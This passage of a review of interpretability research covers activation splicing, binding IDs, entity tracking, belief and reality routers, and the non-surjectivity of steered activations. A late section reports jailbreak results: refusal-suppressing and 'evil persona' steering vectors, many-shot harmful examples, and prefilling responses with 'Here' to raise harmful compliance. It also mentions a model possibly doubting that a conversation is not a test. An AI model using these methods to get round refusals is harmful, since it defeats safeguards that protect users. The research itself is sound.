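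$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \Delta_A = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$$

Subtracting $\Delta_A$ from the activations at "Thailand" completes the exchange, and the model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. This is steering, since the added vector is an average. Feng and Steinhardt scored the answers against the original text, after correcting for the model's general preference for some answers:

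| Change to the activations | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero is more informative than accuracy near 0.5, because a damaged model would guess between the two countries, whereas this one almost always picks the other person's country. Exchanging both sets of tags restores accuracy because each name again shares a tag with its own country. The random vectors show that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

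The reversal also affects the model's inferences. In a harder version, the question adds that the person living in Paris likes tan and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and asks which colour Elizabeth likes. Without intervention, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA was right 73% to 79% of the time. Exchanging one set of tags lowered this to 24% to 28%, about what a clean reversal would give. So changing the tags did more than make a particular country's name more likely.

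Tags from one task often work in another. With three people in the text, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and added ones estimated from texts about which fruit people like. Accuracy rose from chance (0.33) to 0.80, compared with 0.88 for tags estimated from the original task. They found an exception in multiple-choice questions, where a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored the letter and the option together. When a text assigned the letters A and C to "Positive" and "Negative", copying the activations from the end of the word "Negative" also brought in the donor's letter.

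### When a model "believes" a context

Feng and Steinhardt say that a model "believes" a context when its answers are consistent with that context, and that it is "confused" when its answers are consistent with no context. After the exchange of tags, for example, the model "believes" a text in which Alice lives in Thailand's capital. They use these terms only as shorthand and don't claim that models have beliefs in the human sense.

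This rule is easy to apply because it depends only on answers. But it covers only the questions the experimenter asks, and the basic task has just one per person. It is also all-or-nothing, while the results are often rates. About three quarters of the spliced T5's continuations are consistent with both beakers being empty, and the rule doesn't determine whether that is enough to count as belief.

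When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at "France", they kept those at later words in the story, such as "Bob" and "Thailand", at their original values, so only the question and answer could respond to the change. They did this to study how the model uses stored activations rather than how it builds them. The model can evidently work with slightly mismatched activations, but the results don't show what it would have stored about Bob if the new country had been there from the start.

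### Twenty people and three ways to find an answer

These results suggest that the model has a tidy store, in which objects and properties carry matching tags. The tag seems to record the order of the pairs, so researchers often describe this kind of retrieval as positional. The model works out that Bob is in the second pair, then fetches the country from the second pair. (The position here is the pair's place in the list, which stays the same when an experimenter shifts the apparent position of a word.)

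With only two pairs, though, each is either first or last. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found two more mechanisms. The lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer word and points back to it.

The reflexive mechanism exists because of the causal mask. After "Tim loves tea", the answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", which comes before "tea". The mask stops the model from copying "tea" back to the activations at "Tim", so a search for "tea" can't match those activations. But the position of "tea" can hold a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves when the question mentions tea.

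Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of texts for which each of the three mechanisms predicts a different answer. In their example, the recipient text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The donor text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last position of the donor run into the recipient run, at a layer where the vector held the information needed to find the answer but not yet the answer.

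| What the recipient uses from the copied vector | Where it looks in its own text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The second group (positional) | Joe's group | Jam |
| The name "Ann" (lexical) | Ann's group | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | The word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing | Tim's group | Tea |

"Pie" is also the donor's own answer, so the copied vector might contain the answer instead of a pointer to it. To check, they changed the donor so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't occur in the recipient. The patched model didn't answer "cod". The same patch one layer later did produce "cod", so the model could give an answer that was absent from its text. At the earlier layer, the copied vector apparently contained only a pointer, and the recipient had nothing for it to point to.

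With 20 groups, position controlled the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others, and their shares depended on which word in the group the question asked for. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

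The figure of 20% understates the role of position, since it counts only answers from exactly the indicated group. Many of the answers that fitted none of the three mechanisms came from neighbouring groups, as if the model knew only roughly where to look. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore combined the mechanisms in one formula. The score for the answer from group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\mathrm{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\mathrm{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\mathrm{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

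where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list, so it also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. The weights $w$ and the width $\sigma$ come from fitting the formula to the results of patches.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report 95% agreement between this formula and the model. This figure measures the similarity between two probability distributions, with 1 for identical ones, rather than the share of answers predicted correctly. Each distribution from the model is an average over 150 patches. Treating all groups as equally likely already scores 0.5. A purely positional account scores only 0.44 because it often assigns high probability to the wrong group. Removing the positional term from the full formula lowers the score to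 about 0.67, a bigger drop than removing either of the other terms causes.

### Situations that change

In the stories given to LLaMA and Gemma so far, no object moved or changed hands. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts that list the contents of several boxes, describe operations such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then ask about one box. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last word of the query. For objects mentioned in the text, probes could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the queried box (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in were less than 30% accurate (chance is about 12%). The model seems to gather the information it needs when the query arrives, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of every box.

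Tang and colleagues concluded that the model marks an object as removed without regard to the box, a cruder method than its answers suggest. Probes could read which object had left which box from the activations at the box number and at the object's name. Erasing this information at the box number had no effect, but erasing it at the object's name often made the model list the removed object again.

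This shortcut works in the usual tests, where each object appears in only one box, but it should fail in other cases. If the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should still be in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the removal mark brought the object back in 66% of the smaller model's failures and 59% of the larger one's. When an object was removed and later put into another box, the smaller model still left it out in 62% of cases, compared with only 1% for the larger model.

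Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a related pattern for swaps. For example, a model reads that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, is told to swap them, and is asked what Box R contains. The evidence suggests that the Gemma and Llama models they tested keep the original pairs rather than rewriting both records at the swap. When the question mentions Box R, the model converts R's tag into S's and retrieves the sock from the place where the text first mentioned it. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy on this task, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

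One group of these heads appears to carry the pointer, meaning the position to attend to, and not the object at that position. Oh and Demberg copied only the group's attention pattern from a donor whose task required the first item in its list. The recipient's score for its own first item, the rabbit, rose by 6.79. When the donor differed only in its objects, copying the pattern raised the score for the donor's object by just 0.26.

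Where an experimenter should splice depends on whether the model can update its representation of an object at the words that first describe it. The encoder in the beaker experiment could do this after reading later instructions, but a model that reads from left to right can't. If a story says that Anna has a red cup and later that she paints it blue, copying the activations at the first "cup" into another run would bring in a red cup, even though the model correctly answers "blue" in the donor run.

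### Objects in images

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, face the same problem. Several studies found that models such as CLIP, which matches images to captions, treat a scene much like an unordered bag of words, without reliably recording which attribute belongs to which object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that this evidence comes mainly from linear probes and therefore sets out a more general framework for measuring binding.

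Interventions on a newer type of model, in which a language model reads vectors from an image encoder, show something closer to binding IDs. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B four coloured shapes in a two-by-two grid and asked for the colour of one. They estimated the average difference between the attention keys at two places in the grid, then used it to exchange the two objects' keys, much as Feng and Steinhardt had exchanged tags. When they did this in the later layers, where the model retrieves colours, it gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The exchange was much less effective in earlier layers or in all layers at once.

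In images, however, the tag isn't confined to the object. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors of a red square on the left of an image with those of a red square on the right of another image, and did the reverse for a blue square. This kept the colours and changed only the information about order. Replacing the squares alone didn't reliably change the model's answer, but also replacing a strip of background around them did, because the image encoder had spread information about the objects' order over the background. When Cui and colleagues removed this information, the language model partly reconstructed it at the squares, and replacing the squares alone was then enough to change the answer.

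They also strengthened the order signal for photographs that two models had misjudged. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. The strength was chosen separately for each image, which inflates the results for both methods, but the advantage over random directions is large.

### A store of facts or several ways to look them up

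These results could mean that models keep an organized record of the situation, with objects and properties linked by tags. They could also mean that models keep no such record and find answers by several overlapping methods.

The second reading fits the evidence on removals better, since a model with a clean store would have a record of which box the hat had left. But the results on long lists count less against the first reading than they seem to. Feng and Steinhardt changed the item to be retrieved when they replaced "France" with "Italy", while Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last position and so changed where the model retrieved an item from. The three mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe all retrieve an item from the text and differ only in how they select it. The items could be separable even if the model has several ways of selecting them.

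The lexical mechanism is a problem for the clean store, because it works only if the activations at "ale" also carry the name "Ann". A property copied from a donor would then bring along the name of its previous owner. This would matter little in a story with two people, where position is enough to find the answer. In the middle of a list of 20, a lookup by the name "Ann" might fail, because the activations for the copied drink still carry someone else's name. None of these studies tested a splice in the middle of a long list, but their results together predict that it would be less reliable than Feng and Steinhardt's.

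How much a model relies on names depends on its training. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to find the item linked to a coloured shape, using text with at most eight shapes. The model learned to solve the task perfectly by matching positions, and the researchers' probing showed no sign that it had joined each colour to its shape. With more than eight shapes, its accuracy averaged 37.2%. After further training that included images, where an object's position doesn't help to find the answer, the model copied the colour into the activations of the shape, and its accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5%. In three generations of Qwen models, the image-trained versions also relied more on content, relative to position, than the text-only versions.

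So the method that makes properties easiest to transplant was the one that broke down on longer lists, and a model that binds more robustly may be harder to splice one word at a time. An experimenter could copy the owner's name along with the property so the two still match, but that adds a new person to the story and doesn't change what Ann loves.

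## Spliced viewpoints: what a character believes and what is true

Binding gets harder when characters know different things. If Ben moves the key while Anna is out of the room, a model should give different answers about where Anna thinks the key is and where it really is. Splicing experiments suggest that models store what a character believes in much the same way as what is true, and select between the two when they process the question.

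### Lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies short stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the instructions tell the model that characters know only about actions they perform or observe. If a character has no belief about a container, the model should answer "unknown".

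The researchers propose that models find the answer through a series of lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies the same label to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position in the text. The pointer helps form an attention query there, which matches a key that the address helps form, so attention copies the payload to that position.

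Suppose the question is "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The proposed steps are:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. These labels are close relatives of binding IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of Carla's label and the cup's label as an address. The payload is the drink's own label, "second drink".
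3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels move to the last position of the prompt and serve as a pointer.
4. In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves the label "second drink".
5. In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes a pointer itself. It leads back to the word with that label, and this time the model retrieves the word "coffee".

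If the question is what Bob believes about the cup, the pointer combines the first character's label with the second container's label. No drink has that address, so the answer should be "unknown".

### Testing the steps

Prakash and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They chose these models because each answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, whether or not the stories included sentences about who could see whom. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92% with such sentences and 95% without. Most smaller models did far worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 31% with them and 72% without. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

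The clearest experiment copied the vector at the last position of the prompt. In the recipient story, the correct answer is "coffee". In the donor story, Carla and her cup come first, she fills it with tea, and the correct answer is "tea". If the copied vector already contains the retrieved word, the patched model should answer "tea". If it contains only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in its own story and answer "beer", which is neither run's ordinary answer. Both things happened, at different depths:

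| Activations copied into the recipient | Layers where this worked | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Last position of the prompt | 34 to 52 | Beer |
| Last position of the prompt | After 56 | Tea |
| Both drinks, from a donor that tells the same story in reverse order | 33 to 38 | Beer |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' activations frozen | 20 to 34 | Beer |

In the third row, the words stay the same but their labels change. "Beer" comes second in the donor story, so its vector carries the address of the second character and container. A pointer for Carla and the cup now leads to that vector.

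The fourth row tests whether the address and the pointer come from the same label. The donor run changes Carla's label from second to first. With the drinks frozen, this changes the pointer but not the address, and the model retrieves Bob's drink. When the researchers didn't freeze the drinks, the answer usually stayed the same, as expected if both copies changed together.

### Who could see whom

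If the story also includes the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions," Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee. The vector at "coffee" can't reflect this, because the added sentence comes later. Prakash and colleagues propose a separate visibility lookback, in which the model creates a label at this sentence, keeps one copy there as an address and sends another to the words of the question as a pointer.

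The test used a recipient story in which the character can't see the other's action and a donor story in which he can. A successful splice should change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying the visibility sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying the question alone worked after layer 31. Neither worked between these ranges, but copying both together worked from layer 10 onwards. This is probably because copying one part in the middle layers changes only the address or only the pointer, so they no longer match. The experiments don't establish what the model retrieves in this step, but initial evidence suggests it is the label of the character who was seen.

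### One format for beliefs and facts

The questions in the lookback experiments were only about beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) compared beliefs with facts, using texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two statements was random, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour.

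They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace at the colour words that controls the answer about Anna's belief. They then used the same subspace, without further training, to swap colours for the question about reality, and repeated the test in the other direction. The transfer score is the effect on the new question as a share of the effect on the original one, after subtracting the effect of a random subspace. It was 95% in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B.

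Steele and colleagues call this subspace a value slot. The name can mislead, because "blue" and "red" are at different positions in the text. They share a format, like the same field on two different forms. The colour words carry information about which statement they belong to, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a probe could read it perfectly, but the subspace that controls the colour doesn't seem to carry it. The transfer scores don't measure whether changing the believed colour leaves the answer about the real colour unchanged, which modularity would require.

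### Routers

Steele and colleagues found that the model separates belief from reality outside the slot, in subspaces at the last word of the question. They call these subspaces routers. In this experiment, the donor describes a belief about a different object in a different colour, such as a green bowl. The recipient ends with the neutral phrase "The cup is", which models usually complete with the real colour, red. The researchers copied a small subspace from the donor to the recipient's last word.

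The model answered with the believed colour every time, which in the cup example is "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. This indicates that the copied activations determined whose view to report. If they had contained a colour, the model would have answered "green". A router for reality turned questions about belief into questions about the facts just as reliably. The two routers are separate mechanisms, since substituting one for the other produced at most 16% of the normal effect in the three main models, and their subspaces were nearly perpendicular.

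*Mechanist* (2026), which used an AI system to search for mechanisms, also found separable attention heads for factual judgement and for another person's belief. When coordination between them failed, either the other person's belief distorted the factual answer or the facts overrode the belief.

Steele and colleagues also tested whether models use the routers without any splice. Removing the belief router from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace changed little. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the routers, which is something most splicing experiments don't test.

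One check failed in the Qwen models. Copying a belief router into a question that already asks about belief should change nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. The researchers attribute this to donor activations that lie slightly outside the normal range.

A router splice also leaves the described situation unchanged. The cup is still red and Anna still thinks it is blue, but the model now answers a different question about them. To give Anna a new belief, an experimenter would have to change the value slot or the information from which the model infers her belief.

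### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state a character's belief directly or leave the model to infer it. In one of Steele and colleagues' texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol should think the cup is blue, although the text never mentions her belief.

A subspace trained on stated beliefs also controlled inferred ones, and a subspace trained on inferred beliefs also controlled stated ones. Transfer was between 74% and 97% in models without instruction training. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was 47% from stated to inferred beliefs and 89% in the other direction. The two subspaces shared about three of their eight dimensions, which is a large but partial overlap.

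The models reach this shared format differently depending on whether the text describes what a character saw or states what the character believes. Editing the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna changed the answer in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B. When the text stated a belief, adding a sentence about what the character could see left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases in Qwen and 95% in Mistral.

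Evidence can still override a stated belief. When the text stated a belief and then described a repainting that the character saw, GPT-4o-mini reported the new colour 91% of the time. When the character didn't see the repainting, the model kept the stated colour 84% of the time.

Steele and colleagues suggest that models infer a belief through a visibility lookback and write the result into the value slot. This fits the findings of Prakash and colleagues, but the 99% result comes from editing text, not activations. It shows that the answer depends on who saw what, but it doesn't show where in the network the model infers the belief.

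### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

Belief is one of many ways a text can describe something other than the actual situation. A flower can be red in reality, purple in a painting and white in a memory. Formal semantics generally gives each kind of context its own logic. Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces treats them all as products of one operation, which opens a context and assigns values within it.

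Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion study, tested which account better describes three models with about 3 billion parameters. They trained a subspace to control the answer for one type of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied it to others, such as beliefs and memories. If $f$ is the share of answers that change, then

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{f_{\text{other type}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{same type}} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

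For example, rates of 0.83 for other types, 1.00 for the same type and 0.37 for a random subspace give an index of 0.73. The index averaged 0.71 in Falcon3, 0.73 in Qwen2.5 and 0.89 in Pythia. The researchers had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 only just passed, and some individual training runs fell below the threshold.

A subspace that simply carried a colour would also transfer between contexts. An experiment to rule this out used a donor painting in a colour that didn't match the recipient's. The model gave the colour of the recipient's painting, and rarely the donor's.

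Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*. They compared outdated beliefs with outdated photographs and with variables in Python, where `b` keeps the old values after `a` changes if it was created with `b = a.copy()`, but not with `b = a`. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads registered whether the belief, photograph or variable had become outdated. Other heads, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer.

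When both the status and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each changed alone (correlation 0.98). Steering these heads with a direction estimated from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than steering them with a direction estimated from beliefs. The effect was weaker elsewhere, and directions from stories had less than 40% of the normal effect on code. So the model seems to answer classic false-belief questions with fairly general mechanisms, although it may also have some that are specific to beliefs.

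### Hand-built and learned splices

In the companion study, Steele and colleagues copied activations in Qwen2.5-3B along the average difference between painting and reality contexts. This simple splice changed 59% of the answers, barely more than the roughly 56% changed by splices along random directions. Splicing along a learned direction changed 96%. The random result is high because a large splice from the painting context carries over some of that context's colour along almost any direction.

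Because only learned subspaces worked, the possibility of an arbitrary fit is more serious here than in the coding experiments, where plain averages were enough. Steele and colleagues reply that they allowed only linear subspaces, compared them with random ones and tested them on types of context that played no part in training. In one especially useful test, a subspace trained only on the past changed 81% to 90% of answers about the future, compared with about 30% for random subspaces. But the training and test texts had very similar wording and used the same four colours, so this is a limited form of generalization.

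### What a model reports and what it infers

The argument from splices to parts holds only if changing a fact affects everything that depends on it. Steele and colleagues tested this with a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change the person it names. The table gives the share of answers that each subspace changed.

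| Model and training target | Reported colour | Inferred person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, person | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B, colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B, person | 0.29 | 1.00 |

A splice could make Qwen answer that a red cup was blue, even though the model still sent the cup to Ben. An experimenter who asked only about the colour would have counted the splice as a complete success. Steele and colleagues connect the result to evidence that a model's stated reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer.

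The depth of the intervention may explain part of the separation. In Qwen, the researchers intervened at layer 34 of 36, after the main attention heads that write colours to the output, so the subspace might control only the word the model is about to produce. In Falcon3, they intervened at layer 13 of 22, before the output heads, and changing the reported colour also changed the inference about half the time. The researchers also trained each subspace on only one of the two answers, so a different subspace might change both. Pythia couldn't apply the rule, so we can't draw conclusions about it from this test.

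### Contexts inside contexts

A text can place one context inside another. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" describes a past belief, which may differ from her present one. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a subspace trained on the colour in either belief controlled the colour in the other with at least 90% of its normal effect. However, the router for each kind of belief had no effect on questions about the other kind, and the two routers were nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.26.

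Steele and colleagues found the same pattern for a painting of a photograph, a photograph of a painting, and a painting described within a belief. Preliminary results for beliefs about beliefs also fit this pattern. The models generally kept nested contexts apart from simpler ones, except that they often replaced the colour a character might believe something to be with the colour the character did believe it to be.

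The same format for a colour works in a fact, a belief, a painting and a past belief, and this reuse of the value slot supports compositionality. The activations for an object in a context were also close to the sum of one part for the object and another for the context ($R^2$ between 0.92 and 0.95).

A stricter version would require models to build the nested context itself from reusable parts. If each router were a single direction, this might mean

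$$r_{\text{past belief}} = r_{\text{past}} + r_{\text{belief}}$$

If the two parts were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $r_{\text{past belief}}$ and $r_{\text{belief}}$ would be about 0.71. The measured value is much lower, which is evidence against the strict version.

But this is weak evidence, because the researchers trained the routers to separate past beliefs from present ones. Features the two share, including that both are beliefs, don't help to separate them, so the training could have left them out. A better test would add together separately trained routers for the past and for belief, then check whether the sum selects a past belief. Todd and colleagues did something similar with function vectors, but none of these studies tried it with routers.

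### Looking up answers and keeping a record

Much of what lookbacks and routers do happens after the question arrives, so the model may have no representation of the situation at all and may just reread the text when it needs an answer.

The evidence for rereading is fairly strong. In the companion study, a text gave colours to two objects and then mentioned one of them again. A probe at the later mention could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model in their experiments kept an up-to-date record of every box. It seemed to combine the relevant changes to the queried box in parallel, and they found no sign that it worked through them in order from layer to layer.

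However, a lookback uses labels that the model stored at "coffee" before the question arrived, rather than rereading the raw text. These labels connect the drink to Carla and the cup. They are organized information about the situation that the model can use to answer questions it could not have anticipated, so they count as a belief state in the broad sense. But the model seems to lack a standing record, updated after each sentence, of what Bob currently believes about the cup.

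This affects where an experimenter should splice. Changing the pointer at the end of one question changes the answer to that question, but an earlier or separate question would still draw on the original story. To give Bob a lasting new belief, the experimenter would probably have to change what the lookbacks draw on, such as the activations at the sentence about what Bob can see. Prakash and colleagues' results suggest this could work if she makes the change early enough in the network. They didn't test whether one such splice produces consistent answers to many questions.

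### Small texts and mid-sized models

Nearly all these experiments used a few sentence templates with two characters, two locations or a handful of colours. Prakash and colleagues also tried stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models could answer the questions when no character saw another's actions, and further splices in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supported the same mechanism. But none could answer reliably when the stories also included statements about who could see whom, so the visibility lookback remains untested beyond two characters.

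They also tried BigToM, a benchmark with more varied stories. The main steps appeared in similar layers, but the information was in different subspaces, so the same computation can use different directions in different texts. The transfer between paintings, memories and beliefs is therefore less general than it looks, because those texts shared most of their wording. Steele and colleagues did find that routers still work after small changes, such as replacing "believes" with "reckons", but they didn't test ordinary prose.

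Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) give another reason for caution in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*. They trained probes on 12 models and found that changing the prompt without changing the story's meaning could make a character's belief harder to read from the activations. Models' answers can also be fragile, as in a study cited by Sahin and colleagues, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories chosen to be difficult.

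Most of the slot-and-router results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and those on transfer between types of context come from models with about 3 billion. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered the questions about Carol and the painted cup without error, but the researchers could test these models only through their outputs. Larger models might use the same slots and routers, or they might keep a fuller record of the situation.

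## Internal states that no prompt can reach

Most of the spliced situations so far could have been described in text. For example, someone could write a story in which both beakers are empty, or one in which Carla's cup contains beer. Almost certainly no text would produce exactly the spliced activations, but this has little to do with the situations they represent.

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context can accept only a finite number of prompts. At a given layer and position, each prompt produces one vector, so the reachable states are a finite set of points in a continuous space with thousands of dimensions. Such a set has zero volume, so a vector picked at random from the space is unreachable with probability 1.

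### Different prompts, different activations

Two prompts could in principle lead to the same vector, since many steps inside a transformer discard information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. Their argument has four steps:

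1. Take two different prompts and let $h(\theta)$ be the squared distance between their last-position vectors in a model with weights $\theta$.
2. The function $h$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors.
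4. Random starting weights therefore avoid the exceptional set with probability 1, and no finite number of ordinary training steps can move the model into it.

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so it can't hold for every prompt. If a vector has 4,096 16-bit numbers, there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible vectors. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of those prompts must share a last-position vector.

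Such a pair is unlikely to turn up by accident. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no match. Their threshold for a match was a distance below 0.000001, and the smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62.

They also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from one layer's vectors at every position. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the vector there, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations. The same procedure can test whether a state is reachable, because if no token reproduces the vector at some position, no prompt of that length produces the state.

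### Steered and spliced states

Injectivity also implies that most splices are unreachable. In the cup experiment, the copied vector at "cup" could only have come from the donor's text, and the vector at "red" just before it could only have come from the recipient's. No text can begin both ways, so no text produces both vectors.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends the theorem to steering. It proves that adding a random vector, or the usual difference between two averages, almost surely gives activations that match no prompt. An experimenter could choose a vector that makes the activations match another prompt's at one position, but they would almost surely differ at the next.

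The researchers also searched for prompts that would match steered activations in three small chat models. One steering vector suppressed refusals and another induced an "evil" persona. SipIt failed at the first token for every steered prompt. When the researchers instead chose the nearest token at each position, they recovered the original prompt or something very close to it, and the model responded to it as it would without steering. They then put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before the question. With 32 or more, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than without examples.

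Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude that successful steering is not evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. But their proof that prompts can't reach the steered state isn't evidence against it either. The theorem only rules out exact matches between internal states, so it applies even to a steering vector too small to change any answer. They leave open how close a steered state can come to one that a prompt can produce.

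Similar behaviour can also come from quite different activations. When the researchers forced responses to start with the word "Here", Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rate of answering harmful requests rose from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% under steering. A version trained to resist internal manipulation answered none of the requests after "Here", but 91% under steering. The theorem's conclusion is the same for both models, even though this prompt-based method reproduced the steered behaviour only in the first.

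### Situations that text can and can't convey

Nearly every intervention creates a state that no prompt can reach, so it is more useful to ask whether a text could put the model in the same situation. There are three possibilities.

**Some text describes the situation, and the model accepts it.** A story with a brass key and a blue cup is an example. The experimenter can then check the splice against an equivalent text:

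1. Write a text that describes the combined situation.
2. Ask the same questions after the ordinary run on this text and after the spliced run.
3. Compare the probabilities of the answers, including answers to questions that the splice shouldn't affect.
4. Repeat the comparison between two differently worded texts about the same situation, to see how much variation to expect from wording alone.

The activations don't need to match, and because of injectivity they almost certainly won't. If the answers differ much more than they do between paraphrases, the splice either failed to put the model in the intended situation or damaged something else. The beaker experiment didn't include this comparison.

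**A text can describe the situation, but the model wouldn't believe it.** Reading a claim tells the model only that someone made it. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.01, and expects the writer to make it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. After reading it, the model should give it a probability of

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.1}\approx 0.08$$

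A model may not fully believe some claims that it reads in a prompt, such as a statement that the conversation is not a test. A splice might raise the probability it assigns to such a claim to nearly 1. For these claims, the ordinary run doesn't show what the model would do if it believed them, so a mismatch with the spliced run isn't a sign that the splice failed. The experimenter can validate the method on claims that the model does believe when it reads them, but has to assume that the method works equally well on claims that it doubts.

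**No text can describe the situation.** This is rare in English, which can describe almost anything, including impossible things, but it is easy to arrange in a model that reads only board game moves.

### Othello boards that no game produces

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

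*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The model never saw a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When one of the four possible opening moves was chosen and every game that began with it was left out of training, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorized the games.

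Each input token names a square, so the only way to describe a board to the model is to list moves that lead to it. Many arrangements of discs can't result from any legal game. A prompt could list illegal moves, but the rules don't define what board they would produce.

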